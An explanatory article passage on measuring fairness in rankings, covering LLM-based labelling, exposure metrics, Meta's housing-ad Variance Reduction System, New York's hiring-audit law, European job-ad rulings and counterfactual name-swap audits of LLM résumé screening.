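The main constraint on sampling has always been people's time, and LLMs have sharply reduced how much of it is needed. Pinterest uses an LLM to label its samples, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review and about 15 times as fast. Before this, it could measure prevalence only monthly or quarterly.

LLM labels are often about as good as human ones. On test items labelled by Pinterest's experts, the company's LLM was within about 3% of its human reviewers in accuracy. For search results, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites evidence from Microsoft's search engine Bing that LLMs can match or exceed human annotators. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) says that LLMs are often more consistent than people, and that their labels rank competing systems in largely the same order as human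 labels do. But individual scores still often differ from a person's. Pinterest's search model gave exactly the same score as a person 73.7% of the time on a five-point scale, and came within one point 91.7% of the time, according to ZenML's *llm powered relevance assessment for search results*, a vendor's summary.

Researchers who object to replacing people with LLMs make two kinds of argument. The first is that LLMs make different judgements. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that LLMs often marked different parts of a relevant document as useful than people did, and concluded that they can substantially reduce human work but not replace it. Overrating, the subject of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), would be a particular problem for anyone using LLM labels to decide whether a ranking is good enough. Better models may reduce both problems. Pinterest has already replaced the GPT-4-class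 models it started with, and evidence from 2025 probably understates what current models can do.

The other argument does not depend on how good the models are. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) quotes Clarke and Dietz's view that LLM assessments "may themselves represent a strong ranking method", not a valid measure of one. If a company ranks results with one LLM and grades them with a similar one, the two may agree because they make the same mistakes. Relevance also depends on what a particular person needed, which the model can only estimate. The argument seems right for relevance, but it applies less to a written rule, such as a ban on selling guns, where experts can settle most cases.

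When faults are rare, even a very accurate labeller can double the estimate. Take 100,000 impressions, 100 of which break a rule. An LLM that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless items will flag 90 real violations and about 100 harmless ones. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, although the true figure is 0.1%. If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the result with a formula that Dobi and colleagues use:

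$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{measured prevalence} - f}{r - f}$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless items that the LLM wrongly flags and $r$ is the share of violations that it catches. Here, (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.1%.

Pinterest needs people to measure its LLM's error rates. Before launching a measurement, it compares the LLM's labels with the majority label from three people. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to people and regularly retests the LLM on expert-labelled items. These checks have to continue because the content, the rules and the model all change. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) warns that label quality can decline unnoticed without a trustworthy standard.

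False alarms are easier to check than missed violations. In the example, a person could look at all 190 flagged items in about half an hour. The ten missed violations are among the 99,810 items that the LLM passed. If someone rechecked 3,000 of those and found no violations, then by the rule of three there could still be about 100 missed violations, more than the 90 the LLM caught. To learn more without labelling tens of thousands of extra items, the company has to have its human reviewers check the items most likely to be violations, or test the LLM on known violations and assume that the unknown ones are similar.

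## What do exposure metrics measure, and who sets the limit?

Checking a sample works when a reviewer can recognise a faulty item, but not when every item is acceptable and one group of people keeps ranking below another. *Exposure metrics* are designed for this problem. They add up the attention that each person or group can expect and compare it with a fair share. The arithmetic is simple, but somebody has to decide what share is fair and how far a ranking may depart from it.

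### Adding up attention

The calculation gives each position a weight for the attention it attracts. Researchers often use

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

where $j$ is the position. First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place 0.29. If the order varies from one search to the next, Singh and Joachims weight each position by the chance that the person will land there:

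$$\text{exposure}_i = \sum_j P_{i,j} \cdot v_j$$

where $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that person $i$ appears in position $j$. A group's exposure is the average for its members.

Suppose recruitment software ranks ten applicants whose scores fall from 0.80 to 0.71 in steps of 0.01. The first five belong to group A and the last five to group B. Average exposure is 0.59 for A and 0.32 for B, a ratio of 0.54, so members of B get little more than half as much attention. The groups' average scores, 0.78 and 0.73, are much closer. A metric that counted only who was on the list would give a ratio of 1, because each group has five people on it.

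### What counts as a fair share

Singh and Joachims describe several standards and do not claim that any one suits every use. The simplest is parity, under which both groups should get the same average exposure. Parity can make a ranking only slightly less useful. In their example of six applicants, it lowered a standard measure of the ranking's usefulness to employers by 0.4%. But parity ignores merit. If only 1% to 3% of employers had found the women suitable, parity would have produced the same order, and about every second place would have gone to someone almost no employer found suitable.

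Another standard makes exposure proportional to merit, measured by the group's average relevance score:

$$\frac{\text{exposure}_A}{\text{merit}_A} = \frac{\text{exposure}_B}{\text{merit}_B}$$

In the example of ten applicants, the exposure ratio should then be 0.73 / 0.78, or 0.94. The actual ratio of 0.54 gives group A 73% more exposure per point of score. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, says this standard rests on the value judgement that people should get only as much exposure as they "deserve" on relevance. Sorting by score also rests on a value judgement, that a lead of 0.01 in score can justify a much larger lead in attention.

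A single list often can't deliver the right proportions, because each position brings a fixed amount of attention. Singh and Joachims therefore vary the order. Their software chooses the probability of each applicant appearing in each position, making the ranking as useful as possible within the fairness rule. It then converts the probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings and draws one for each user. In the example, it could alternate the two groups down the list, with a member of A first in 65% of lists and a member of B first in 35%. Average exposure would be 0.47 for A and 0.44 for B, which gives the required ratio of 0.94. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that an employer who repeats a search sees the same order.

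Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, also average over repeated runs of the same search, but they compare individual items within a grade of relevance. Under their principle of *equal expected exposure*, no item should get more or less than another of the same grade. If an employer regards all ten applicants as simply "suitable", each should get an exposure of 0.45 on average, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.79 no longer matters. An auditor can then measure how far the ranking is from this target by adding up the squared differences:

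$$\sum_i (\text{exposure}_i - \text{target}_i)^2$$

*Equity of Attention* (2018) follows each person over many different rankings. Position affects everybody, whatever group they belong to, and a ranking that always puts the same person second will build up unfairness with every search. The standard compares total attention with total relevance:

$$\frac{\sum_t a_{i,t}}{\sum_t r_{i,t}} = \frac{\sum_t a_{k,t}}{\sum_t r_{k,t}}$$

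where $a_{i,t}$ is the attention person $i$ gets in ranking $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is their relevance to it. Suppose two equally good hosts on a holiday rental site always appear first and second, in the same order. After 100 searches, one has a total exposure of 100 and the other 63. If the site swapped them in half of the searches, each would have about 82. *What's in a Query* (2025) applies the same idea as searches arrive, reordering each new list without knowing what people will search for next.

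Averaging exposure over time suits hosts and drivers, who appear in thousands of rankings. It does much less for a job applicant. Someone placed last in the draw for the only vacancy they want gains nothing from the fact that other draws would have put them first. When ten people are listed for a single vacancy, the recruiter would do better to read all ten files carefully than to randomise their order and stop at the third.

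Exposure can be unequal among the people who view a ranking, as well as among the people ranked in it. For example, a system might show a job vacancy mainly to men. The main legal cases concern viewers. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) measures exposure separately for each pair of user and item, so an analyst can total it by user or by item.

### Housing advertisements on Meta

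In June 2022, the US Justice Department accused Meta of breaching the Fair Housing Act by using algorithms that relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw housing advertisements. The parties settled within days. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta had to pay the maximum penalty of $115,054 and build a system that it named the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

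The system compares two sets of percentages for each advertisement. The *eligible ratio* describes the people who could have seen it, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. It is each group's share of all the advertising impressions those users received in that time. The *delivery ratio* is each group's share of the impressions of this particular advertisement. The *variance* is half the sum of the differences:

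$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_g |\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g|$$

If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and the delivery ratio is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%. This is roughly the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to the other. The measure gives every impression the same weight, regardless of position. It also has no term for merit or interest, which makes it a form of parity.

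Meta uses an automatic auction to choose each advertisement a user sees. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the VRS measures variance while an advertisement is running and raises or lowers the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. A higher bid makes the advertisement more likely to be shown to that user. The model that chooses the adjustment uses the latest variance figure and a mathematical summary of the user, but does not receive the user's race or sex.

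The settlement limits how many advertisements may have a high variance. The table shows the target and actual percentages of advertisements within the variance limit, for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The figures come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) by the consulting firm Guidehouse and from the firm's reports of March and October 2024.

| Limit on variance | First target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Later target | Sep–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
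|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2 | 81.6 | 84.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3 | 56.7 | 61.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |

Meta met every target in these periods, though only narrowly for race at the end of 2023. The targets are not especially strict. With an evenly split audience, a 10% variance allows one group to get 60% of the impressions and the other 40%, a ratio of 0.67. For race, 19% of advertisements may exceed the 10% limit by any amount. The odd decimals in the targets suggest that the negotiators started from what Meta's system could achieve, not from a view about how much inequality is acceptable.

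Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies for each advertisement, and its figures have matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence that the totals are right. Guidehouse also tests Meta's process on invented data, but Imana and colleagues point out that it has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and runs no test advertisements of its own.

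The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Its case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse, the latest covering May to August 2024. It is unclear whether Meta has kept to the same limits since the oversight was due to end.

### Meeting the target without helping people

Imana and colleagues identify three ways in which Meta could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people a chance to see housing advertisements.

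The settlement counts impressions rather than the number of people who see an advertisement. Suppose Meta showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the audience were evenly split between men and women, the variance would be zero, even though only one woman had seen the advertisement. Counting the different people in each group who saw it would fix this.

The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, so Meta could concentrate on small ones. Imana and colleagues studied about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion impressions in total. If the largest 19% of advertisements had been exempt from a limit, it would not have covered 79% of impressions, compared with 19% if the exemptions had been random. They assume that the sizes of housing advertisements vary in a similar way. They do not show that Meta did concentrate on small advertisements,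 and Guidehouse's results are slight evidence that it did not. In mid-2024, advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than all those with at least 300. But an advertisement with 1,001 impressions is still small, so separate targets for large advertisers would be a worthwhile safeguard.

Finally, Meta could equalise exposure by *levelling down*, which means showing an advertisement to fewer people in the better-served group without showing it to any more in the other. Imana and colleagues tested for this by running pairs of identical advertisements, one with the VRS and one without, for 24 hours and $20 each. The VRS switches on when an advertiser labels an advertisement as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised other things, such as golf and university courses, and labelled one of each pair as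 housing.

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex. Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases. With it, the variance was below 10% in every case and below 5% in 15. But the advertisements with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. One advertisement was for a hair product that the researchers expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of this advertisement when the VRS was on.

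The finding about variance is weaker than it looks. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average result of the advertisements that used the VRS. Those advertisements were therefore bound to look fairly close to that baseline. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate, but the two versions may have faced different competition from other advertisers, because the researchers showed them to different sets of people to stop them from competing with each other. Repeating each test on three random audiences reduces this problem but does not remove it.

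Fairness seems possible without this loss of reach. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget, and report that this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost. A future settlement could set a minimum for total reach as well as a maximum for variance.

Meta has also applied the VRS to job and credit advertisements, as it planned in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), but it has no agreed targets for them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advertisement three times under each label. About 43–44% of its audience was Black when they labelled it as housing, compared with 55–60% under the job and credit labels and 60–65% with no label. One advertisement is limited evidence, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much more weakly where no court was enforcing a target.

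### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year an independent auditor must compare the software's results by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary.

The auditor calculates the percentage of each group that the software selects or, if the software scores people instead, the percentage of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate among the groups to get an *impact ratio*. Neither calculation takes rank into account.

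Suppose the ten applicants in the earlier example were the top ten out of 200, with 100 from each group. The software selected five from each group, so the impact ratio for selection is 1. If 50 people in each group scored above the median, the impact ratio for scores is also 1. But group A took all of the top five places, so the exposure ratio within the list is 0.54. The impact ratio for scores would still be 1 even if all ten people on the shortlist came from group A, as long as 50 people in each group scored above the median. This is because it compares the groups at around 100th place, and the recruiter never looks that far down the ranking.

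The law also does not set a minimum ratio. US regulators have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring, but Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with this law, though it may have violated others.

Many employers may fall outside the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore decide that its ranking is one consideration among several and skip the audit. The European Commission's draft reading of the AI Act is much broader and covers software that appreciably influences the decision.

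This makes the law hard to enforce. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often didn't know that software had screened them, so they could not complain. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of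 the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

Two European equality bodies have dealt with unequal exposure without a metric of this kind. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights organisation, and the campaign group Global Witness had requested the assessment. The Institute found that Facebook showed advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

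France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 in a case brought by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It found that Facebook showed ads for mechanics almost exclusively to men and ads for preschool teachers mainly to women, according to Kumararajah's *Facebook’s job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to set out corrective measures. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

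Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. This standard does not require an agreed percentage. An almost entirely male audience for a mechanic's job is suspicious under any reasonable metric, and the company then has to explain it. The advertiser's intentions do not matter, even if the employer asked Facebook to show the vacancy to everyone.

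The lack of a number makes the rulings harder to apply to less extreme cases. If 58% of the people who see a vacancy are men, Meta cannot tell from the rulings whether it has to act. Neither body can impose its conclusion as a court can, so a company that disagrees may wait for someone to sue. The US settlement, by contrast, sets a clear number that a court can enforce, but only for housing, and an advertisement with a variance of 9.9% gets no further scrutiny.

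### How reliable are the inputs?

**The attention curve** is usually an assumption. The table compares different curves on the same ranking of ten applicants, with group A in places 1 to 5 and group B in places 6 to 10.

| Assumed attention | B's exposure as a share of A's |
|---|---|
| The recruiter reads all ten equally | 1.00 |
| $1/\log_2(1+\text{position})$ | 0.54 |
| Each place gets 80% of the attention of the place above | 0.33 |
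| $1/\text{position}$ | 0.28 |
| The recruiter stops after five | 0.00 |

Anyone who wants a particular answer can choose a curve relating attention to position that produces it. Even a good curve can be wrong for a particular page. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position would suggest, as a photograph might in a column of plain text.

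It is best to measure attention rather than assume it. A site can shuffle some of its lists and see how clicks change with position, as the two literature services described earlier did. An employer can look up which files its recruiters opened. If an auditor has to assume a curve, they should publish the result under several. In the table, group B gets less exposure under every curve except equal reading, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not.

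**Merit** is harder to measure, because the scores usually come from the system under review. Suppose the two groups are equally good, but the software underrates group B and gives it an average score of 0.42, against 0.78 for A. The "fair" exposure ratio is then 0.42 / 0.78, or 0.54, which is the same as the list's actual ratio. A badly biased ranking would therefore get a perfect result, because the metric measures only whether exposure matches the scores, not whether the scores are right. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that they assume the true relevance is known, and that in practice a model has to estimate it, possibly with bias. They point to techniques that correct for the effect of position on clicks, but those would not help if employers click on fewer women because of prejudice.

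Parity ignores merit, so it avoids the problem and would flag this list. But it would also flag a list in which group B really was less suitable. To tell these cases apart, someone needs evidence from outside the system, such as the views of recruiters who read the files without seeing the ranking. Employers sometimes suggest using later job performance, but they have it only for the people they hired.

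Data on **group membership** is often missing. Meta does not record its users' race, so it estimates it from surnames and postcodes and assigns a person to a group when the probability passes 50%. Wrong assignments can hide a difference in delivery. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half White, and 65% of an advertisement's impressions go to White users, so the true variance is 15%. If the method puts a random 20% of each group in the other group, the delivery ratio appears to be 59% to 41%, so the measured variance is 9% and the advertisement passes.

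Meta also adds random noise to the racial totals to protect users' privacy. In its first report, Guidehouse ran the same invented data through Meta's process 30 times, and the variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, so the figure for any single advertisement is unreliable. On average, the noise reduced the share of advertisements within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. Because the noise tended to make Meta's results look worse, it probably does not explain why Meta met its targets.

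An auditor who knows the error rates can manage these problems. In the example, mislabelling shrinks the variance to 60% of its true size, so dividing 9% by 0.6 recovers the true 15%. To find the error rates, Meta could ask a sample of volunteers for their race and compare the answers with its estimates. But the correction assumes that mistakes are random, which may not be true. If the Black users the method misses are those with common English surnames, and Meta's system also treats those users differently, the correction will be wrong.

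Group averages can also hide differences within a group. If six applicants are ranked with women first, fifth and sixth and men second, third and fourth, the women's average exposure is higher than the men's (0.58 against 0.52), although two of the three women are at the bottom. Comparing individuals of similar merit would reveal this. Exposure also doesn't guarantee a benefit, since a prejudiced recruiter can undo a fair ranking by passing over the women. And more exposure is not always better for the viewer, as the concern about repeated exposure on TikTok illustrates.

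### Who made the choices

Several inputs to an exposure report are value judgements, so a person could check all the arithmetic and still disagree with the conclusion. Different people made these judgements in each legal case.

| Choice | Meta's housing advertisements | Local Law 144 | Dutch and French rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to count | Impressions | People selected, or scoring above the median | How job advertisements reach men and women |
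| The fair share | The group's share of recent advertising impressions in the audience | The rate of the best-treated group | No formula |
| The permitted gap | 5% and 10%, with exceptions | None set | No number, but Meta can try to justify a difference |
| Who decided | Meta and the Justice Department | The city, which left the gap to employers | The equality bodies |
| Who checks | A firm that Meta pays | An auditor that the employer hires | The equality bodies, after a complaint |

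The baseline may be the most important choice in the first column, though it is the least visible. Meta and the Justice Department measured fairness against the audience that the advertiser had targeted, giving more weight to people who use Meta more. If a landlord's targeting produces an audience that is 80% White, an advertisement that Meta shows to 80% White users has a variance of zero. The settlement partly addresses this by separately barring targeting options that directly describe race or sex. But an auditor who used the city's population as the baseline could reach a very different result from the same impressions.

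Exposure metrics are still worth using despite these problems. Employers and platforms that don't use one also distribute attention by some standard, usually whatever order the scores produce. A metric makes that standard explicit enough to argue about. More people should have a say in it than in the US settlement, where a company and a government department set the limits for people looking for housing. A regulator could publish the proposed baseline, attention curve and limit for comment before anyone calculates a result, so that nobody can choose them to suit the result.

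## Would the ranking change if one fact about a person were different?

An exposure metric can show that women rank below men, but not why. The software may have ranked the women lower because of their sex, or the men may have had more experience. A *counterfactual audit* looks for the cause by comparing the actual ranking with the one that a different input or rule would have produced. To test an input, the auditor changes one fact about one person, such as a first name, and runs the ranking again.

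Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the name. In the best-known study, from 2004, applications with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* An auditor can test ranking software on thousands of such pairs without wasting any recruiter's time.

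### Matched versions, same competitors

The auditor first chooses an attribute and decides how it shows in the file. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, chose gender as shown by grammar. A French web developer is a *développeur* or a *développeuse*, so a profile can reveal someone's sex even without a name. The researchers, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, had an LLM rewrite 669 invented profiles in the other gender, keeping the same skills and experience.

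The auditor then ranks both versions against the same competitors:

$$\text{rank} = 1 + \text{number of competitors with a higher score}$$

The effect of the change is the difference between the two ranks.

Auditors do not always hold the competitors fixed. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) changed all 100 applicants for a job at once and ranked the changed versions only against one another. If the software took 0.05 off every woman's score, the order of a list made up entirely of women would not change, so comparing ranks would miss the penalty. Their audit also compares scores, which would reveal it.

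### One changed name among ten applicants

The ten applicants from the earlier example have scores that fall from 0.80 to 0.71 in steps of 0.01, and the recruiter invites the top five. Peter is in 4th place. When the auditor changes his name to Petra, his score drops by 0.035 and nobody else's score changes.

| Applicant | Score before | Place before | Score after | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
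| Peter, renamed Petra | 0.77 | 4 | 0.735 | 7 |
| Eva | 0.76 | 5 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Finn | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Gita | 0.74 | 7 | 0.74 | 6 |

An auditor can measure this change in several ways:

- **Shift in rank.** The renamed applicant falls three places.
- **Pairs that swap order.** Ten applicants make 45 pairs, and three of those pairs swap, or 6.7%. Researchers often report *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, which here is 0.87. Two identical rankings score 1.
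- **Change at the cut-off.** Four of the original five stay on the shortlist, so it retains 80% of its members.

The last measure can look much smaller if the auditor divides by all the applicants. In the audit by Yashwant and colleagues, at most 3.2% of applicants crossed the cut-off in either direction, which was within the 5% that the researchers allowed. But each shortlist had only ten places for 100 applicants, so 3.2% meant that 16% of the people on the original shortlists lost their places.

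Changing one person's place in a ranking always changes someone else's. Eva, Finn and Gita each rise one place, and Finn gets an interview although nothing about him has changed. If the real applicant is Petra and the software underrates her, Finn has an interview only because of that fault, and he will lose it when somebody corrects the ranking.

The test does not show which version is ranked correctly, because the software may underrate Petra or overrate Peter. Adding a version with no name does not fully settle this. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models rated résumés with either men's or women's names lower than the nameless résumé, while others rated named résumés higher.

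The shift in rank also depends on how close the competitors' scores are. If the ten scores were 0.05 apart, the same penalty of 0.035 would not change anyone's rank. An auditor should therefore report the change in score as well as the change in rank.

### When the ranking changes by itself

Before attributing a change in the ranking to the name, the auditor has to find out how much the ranking varies when nothing relevant has changed. Some software calculates a fixed score for each profile and gives the same list every time, but an LLM may give different lists, for two reasons.

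A recommendation can change by chance, even when every fact about the person stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same invented patients ten times and compared its recommendations for their care. Two runs on the same patient disagreed 8.7% of the time, and the rate for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Developers can reduce this variation by making the model always choose its most probable next word. With that setting, three of four models on the researchers' own machines gave the same recommendation for a patient every time, but a model accessed over the internet still varied.

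The order in which the prompt lists the candidates can also change the ranking. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small LLMs rank 25 films or books, with the same items listed in 20 different orders. They removed all randomness from the process, yet changing the input order alone swapped 15% to 21% of pairs between two rankings, and Kendall's tau averaged only 0.58 to 0.70.

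The order of candidates also affects newer and larger models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four LLMs sets of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was most likely to win when it came last. With only two résumés, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. Other researchers have found a preference for candidates listed first, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction and has to measure the effect in the system under review.

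Ordinary quality tests may not reveal any of this. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared models that were almost equally good at ranking documents. When the researchers reshuffled the input, the sets of documents that passed the threshold overlapped by 66% for one model and 84% for another.

### Separating the effect from the noise

The auditor can start by running the unchanged ranking several times, both in the same order and in shuffled orders. When they test the changed name, they should use the same set of orders for both versions.

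It also helps to compare the result with the effect of a change that should not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that an LLM changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded a single sentence, so the 14.9% alone does not show gender bias. For a résumé, an auditor could replace Peter with another common man's name. If that moves the applicant as far as changing Peter to Petra does, the shift with Petra is not evidence that the ranking responds to sex.

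Counting changes is a weak test even then, because it ignores their direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of changed outcomes is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{2} + (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of a given outcome under each version, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the rates at which each version disagrees with itself. Suppose an applicant makes the shortlist in 60% of runs as a man and 50% as a woman. The versions disagree with themselves 48% and 50% of the time, so noise alone would produce a flip rate of about 49%. The actual rate is 50%. A loss of ten percentage points, which matters a great deal to the applicant, adds a single point to the flip rate.

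The effect becomes obvious when the auditor counts the changes in each direction. If 1,000 applicants have these chances and the auditor runs each version once, about 300 will make the shortlist only as a man and 200 only as a woman. Without an effect, the two numbers should be about equal, and a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. This comparison is *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes. It can miss an effect that helps women in some jobs and hurts them equally in others, so the auditor should also check each kind of job separately.

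If an audit finds no disparity, auditors should also check whether it could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of known size in some of their data. Their method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely making this check.

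### What audits of résumé ranking have found

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, produced the figures people still cite most. They tested three *embedding models*, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can calculate how closely a résumé matches a job. They put 120 names on 554 real résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each job.

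White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Each test covered one model and one occupation, so these percentages show how often a group's names did better but not by how much. The result for race depended heavily on the choice of names. In the main experiment, the White names were more common in ordinary text than the Black names, as they are in the American population. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

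Later audits of chatbots have mostly found the opposite. Gao and colleagues asked 14 LLMs whether to call an applicant for a first interview, using 24,024 pairs of Black and White names for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, recommended interviews for White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no clear difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas later models favoured women by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear difference by race or sex.

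Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 LLMs to choose between two CVs, then swapped the names and asked again. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When the models rated each CV separately, the difference almost disappeared. A forced choice between two similar candidates can make a tiny preference visible, just as a small difference in score can decide who makes a shortlist. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well out of date.

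Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, they could rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four, while being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places.

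For chatbots and English-language names, then, average effects now seem small, and where they exist they tend to favour women and minorities. This does not show that hiring software in general is unbiased. Jouanneau and colleagues tested 11 embedding models in November 2026 and found almost no effect of gendered wording in English or Dutch. In French, however, one older model moved profiles by an average of 525 places among about 4,000, nearly always in favour of the masculine version. An employer who audited that model only in English would have missed this. Most of the movement was far below where a recruiter would look, but the top ten changed too, and only 20% of the profiles that reached it in either version did so in both. For the most accurate model in the test, the figure in French was 74%, with almost no consistent advantage for either sex.

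Small average differences can also hide large differences for individuals. Roy and colleagues found no overall penalty for surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes, but one model scored the same altered résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and some differences went in the opposite direction, so they may be partly noise, but a low score can hurt an applicant either way. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in nearly a million LLM-written résumé summaries. The facts stayed largely the same under different names, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this made outcomes less stable in both directions, which an audit of averages could miss.

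### Is a changed name a changed person?

A name suggests social class, age and nationality as well as race and sex, so changing it does not isolate the effect of race or sex. Wilson and Caliskan's reversal shows that even how common a name is can decide the result. Using many names per group, matched for these associations, reduces the problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that the test shows whether the system reacts to a piece of text. That is often enough for hiring, because a name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, and a ranking that changes with it is faulty whatever the name suggests.

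If changing the name leaves the ranking the same, the system may still react to other signs of sex or race. Yashwant and colleagues recall a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Changing the name on a résumé without that word would not have revealed this. Auditors can change such signs too, one at a time and then together, but they have to think of them first. Removing names from applications has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that a person's identity can be inferred from the prose of a résumé even without the identifying details.

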